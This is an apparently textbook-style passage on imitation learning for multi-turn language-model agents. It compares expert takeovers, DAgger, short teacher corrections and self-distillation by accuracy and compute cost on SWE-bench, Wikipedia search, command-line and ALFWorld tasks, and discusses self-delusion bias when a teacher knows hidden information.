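*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes training a student model to fix software bugs. The student starts on a bug, and at a random point within the first 30 turns the teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, takes over and finishes. The researchers keep the attempt only if the repaired program passes its tests, and they train the student only on the teacher's turns. Before this training, a student with 32 billion parameters solved 31.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of software repair. Training on 3,000 full demonstrations by the teacher raised this to 36.0%. A mixture of 961 demonstrations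 and 961 takeovers, about a third less data, raised it to 39.0%. Nearly all of the gain disappeared when the researchers also trained on the student's turns.

However, counting only the attempts that pass the tests understates how much the teacher has to write. In the first set of problems, 62% of the takeovers ended in a working repair. In a second, harder set, only 12% did, so most of what the teacher wrote there was wasted.

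Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stayed closer to the original algorithm. The teacher, a model with 30 billion parameters, writes the action it would take at every turn. A random draw then decides whether the program carries out the teacher's action or the student's. The results on SWE-bench Verified were:

| Training | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion |
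|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO, on a smaller set of tasks) | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Imitation of successful demonstrations | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| Distillation on the student's own attempts | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger required the teacher to work through about as many attempts as imitation did. For the imitation run, the teacher attempted 2,338 tasks, and the researchers kept the 684 attempts that succeeded. For DAgger, the teacher labelled five batches of 512 attempts, or 2,560 in all, and the researchers discarded only those that ended without a valid submission. Li and colleagues still list the cost of running the teacher among the method's limitations.

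*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) gives the most careful accounts, because its cost for each method includes everything the teacher produces, even text that is later discarded. The student first trains on full demonstrations. It then attempts tasks by itself, and the teacher continues from a random point in each attempt for a set number of steps. On questions that require searching Wikipedia, two teacher steps per attempt beat the best model trained on demonstrations alone by 0.5 points, at 20% lower cost. On command-line tasks, three steps beat it by 5.4 points at 83% lower cost, although the uncertainty on that gain runs from 0.4 to 10.4 points. On ALFWorld's household tasks, the student improved clearly only when the teacher continued to the end of the task, which cost just 5% less than the best demonstration-only model.

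Letting the teacher take a few steps instead of one adds little to the cost, because the teacher has to read the whole history before its first action but can reuse most of that reading for the next few actions at about a tenth of the price. On the command-line tasks, three steps cost 11% more than one and scored 7.8 points higher. Calling the teacher only for attempts that the student had failed, and keeping only the teacher's successes, cut the cost by 30% on the Wikipedia questions and 42% on ALFWorld, compared with continuing every attempt to the end. Accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points respectively, and the second difference could be due to chance.

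Brief corrections also used less compute than the alternatives. On the Wikipedia questions, one-step corrections took the equivalent of 0.37 hours on a machine with eight H100 processors, with the teacher's fees converted into machine time. Two forms of reinforcement learning needed 1.67 and 2.09 hours to reach the same accuracy.

### Does a takeover give an interventional label?

These gains provide little evidence about self-delusion, because all three teachers received the same history as the student and no extra information about the task. Without θ in the teacher's prompt, the labels mainly correct compounding error.

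A teacher can still have information that its prompt doesn't contain. The teacher for the Wikipedia questions has 235 billion parameters and has memorized many facts that its 3-billion-parameter student has not. The ALFWorld teacher had been trained by reinforcement learning on the full set of training tasks, including the 32 used for teaching, so it may have memorized where some objects were. In such cases, the memorized information acts as θ.

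Suppose the teacher does know θ. Its first action after a takeover is a sound interventional label, because the student produced everything before it. The next action follows one that the informed teacher chose, so the bias begins to return. In the bandit, suppose the student pulls arm 3 without success, then the teacher takes over and also pulls it without success. The teacher then names arm 3 again 17% of the time. The correct figure for a student that made both pulls is 11%, and the figure from pure recordings is 35%. A few teacher steps are therefore better than a long continuation in this respect too, and the first step is the best, although it is the most expensive to obtain.

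Mixing control turn by turn has a similar effect. In the study by Li and colleagues, the teacher took every turn in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% in the remaining three. If an informed demonstrator made 60% of the first pulls in the bandit, a learner would return to arm 3 after one failure with probability 0.204, about halfway between the correct 0.138 and the deluded 0.267. An informed teacher's share of the turns would have to keep falling towards zero for the learner to approach the correct probability.

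A teacher without θ has the opposite problem, because the student's actions can delude it. Lauffer and colleagues rewrite the student's history in the teacher's own format without indicating that another model produced it. If the student has guessed that the author is "Maxwell", the teacher may treat the name as something it established itself and continue from there. Labeling the turns that came from a weaker model would take almost no effort and might help.

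Two ways of filtering the data save money or training time but could put back some of the bias that the labels were meant to remove. Keeping only successful takeovers favours lucky guesses, which then look like informed choices, as in the prize-or-frog problem. Calling the teacher only after the student has failed selects for values of θ that made the student's actions wrong.

### The compute bill for self-distillation

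Self-distillation is another way to reduce the work of labeling. A copy of the model, given one written solution per problem, acts as the teacher and scores every token of the student's text, so nobody has to judge the steps one by one.

OPSD samples far less text than GRPO, but sampling is only part of the compute. Robert and Qader contrast GRPO, which samples eight attempts of up to 16,000 tokens for each problem, with OPSD, which samples one of at most 1,024. The upper limits differ by a factor of 125. However, OPSD also has to run both the teacher and the student over the attempt before it can update the student. With budgets equalised, they report 20.6 seconds per training step for OPSD and 11.2 for GRPO, for a model with 8 billion parameters on eight H100 processors.

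At those speeds, OPSD saves time only if it needs less than about 54% as many steps. It often does, because it improves early in training, though the gains may not last. A run with the smallest model takes about fifteen minutes on four H100s.

### When interaction is not worth paying for

If nothing is hidden, a designer may be paying for labels that add nothing. Foster and colleagues prove that cloning with log loss from a deterministic demonstrator falls short of the demonstrator's reward by at most

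8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ. R is the largest total reward available in an episode, N is the number of policies the learner can represent, and n is the number of recordings. For a task worth 1 point, a thousand possible policies and a thousand recordings, the gap is at most 0.085 with 95% confidence. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. It matters only if longer tasks offer more reward or need more complicated policies.

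This guarantee fails when θ is hidden, because the learner then cannot represent the demonstrator's policy. When the learner can represent it and uses one policy for all time steps, querying the demonstrator does not help in general. This is also true when the demonstrator acts partly at random, although the gap then shrinks more slowly, as 1/√n. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, clones did no worse on long episodes than on short ones.

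Asking the demonstrator questions can still help in particular tasks. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first action follows a very complicated pattern, but a simple second action can repair any mistake. Cloning has to learn the pattern, while DAgger learns the repair from a handful of episodes.

In the language-agent studies, interaction helped even though the teachers had no extra information in their prompts, which seems to contradict the theorem. It probably helped because the students could not represent their teachers' policies. A model with 4 billion parameters cannot exactly copy one with 30 billion, so it makes mistakes its teacher would not and benefits from seeing how to recover from them. Interaction is therefore most clearly wasted when the learner is as capable as the demonstrator and sees everything the demonstrator saw.

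### Recordings first, corrections afterwards

Several of these results favour learning the task from recordings first and interacting only at the end. The padlock game was one example, and Lauffer and colleagues also found that combining demonstrations and takeovers worked better than using either alone. A learner that already has some skill also does less damage while practising, and wastes fewer labels on situations it will soon stop reaching.

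A small number of labels can distinguish the correct prediction from the deluded one. After one failed pull of arm 3, about 60 labels are enough on average to make the correct prediction 20 times as likely as the deluded one. After five failures, about seven labels are enough because the two predictions differ more. A network needs more labels than this because it has to generalise across many histories.

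The order of training matters when θ is hidden. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* trains its final model from scratch on demonstrations and corrections together, with three corrections for every demonstration on the Wikipedia questions. With an informed demonstrator, the same mixture in the bandit would leave the learner returning to arm 3 with probability 0.163 instead of 0.138. Training on the corrections last, without the demonstrations, would remove this difference, but the model might forget some of what the demonstrations taught it. Keeping the first action of each demonstration, which is always a sound label, would reduce that risk.
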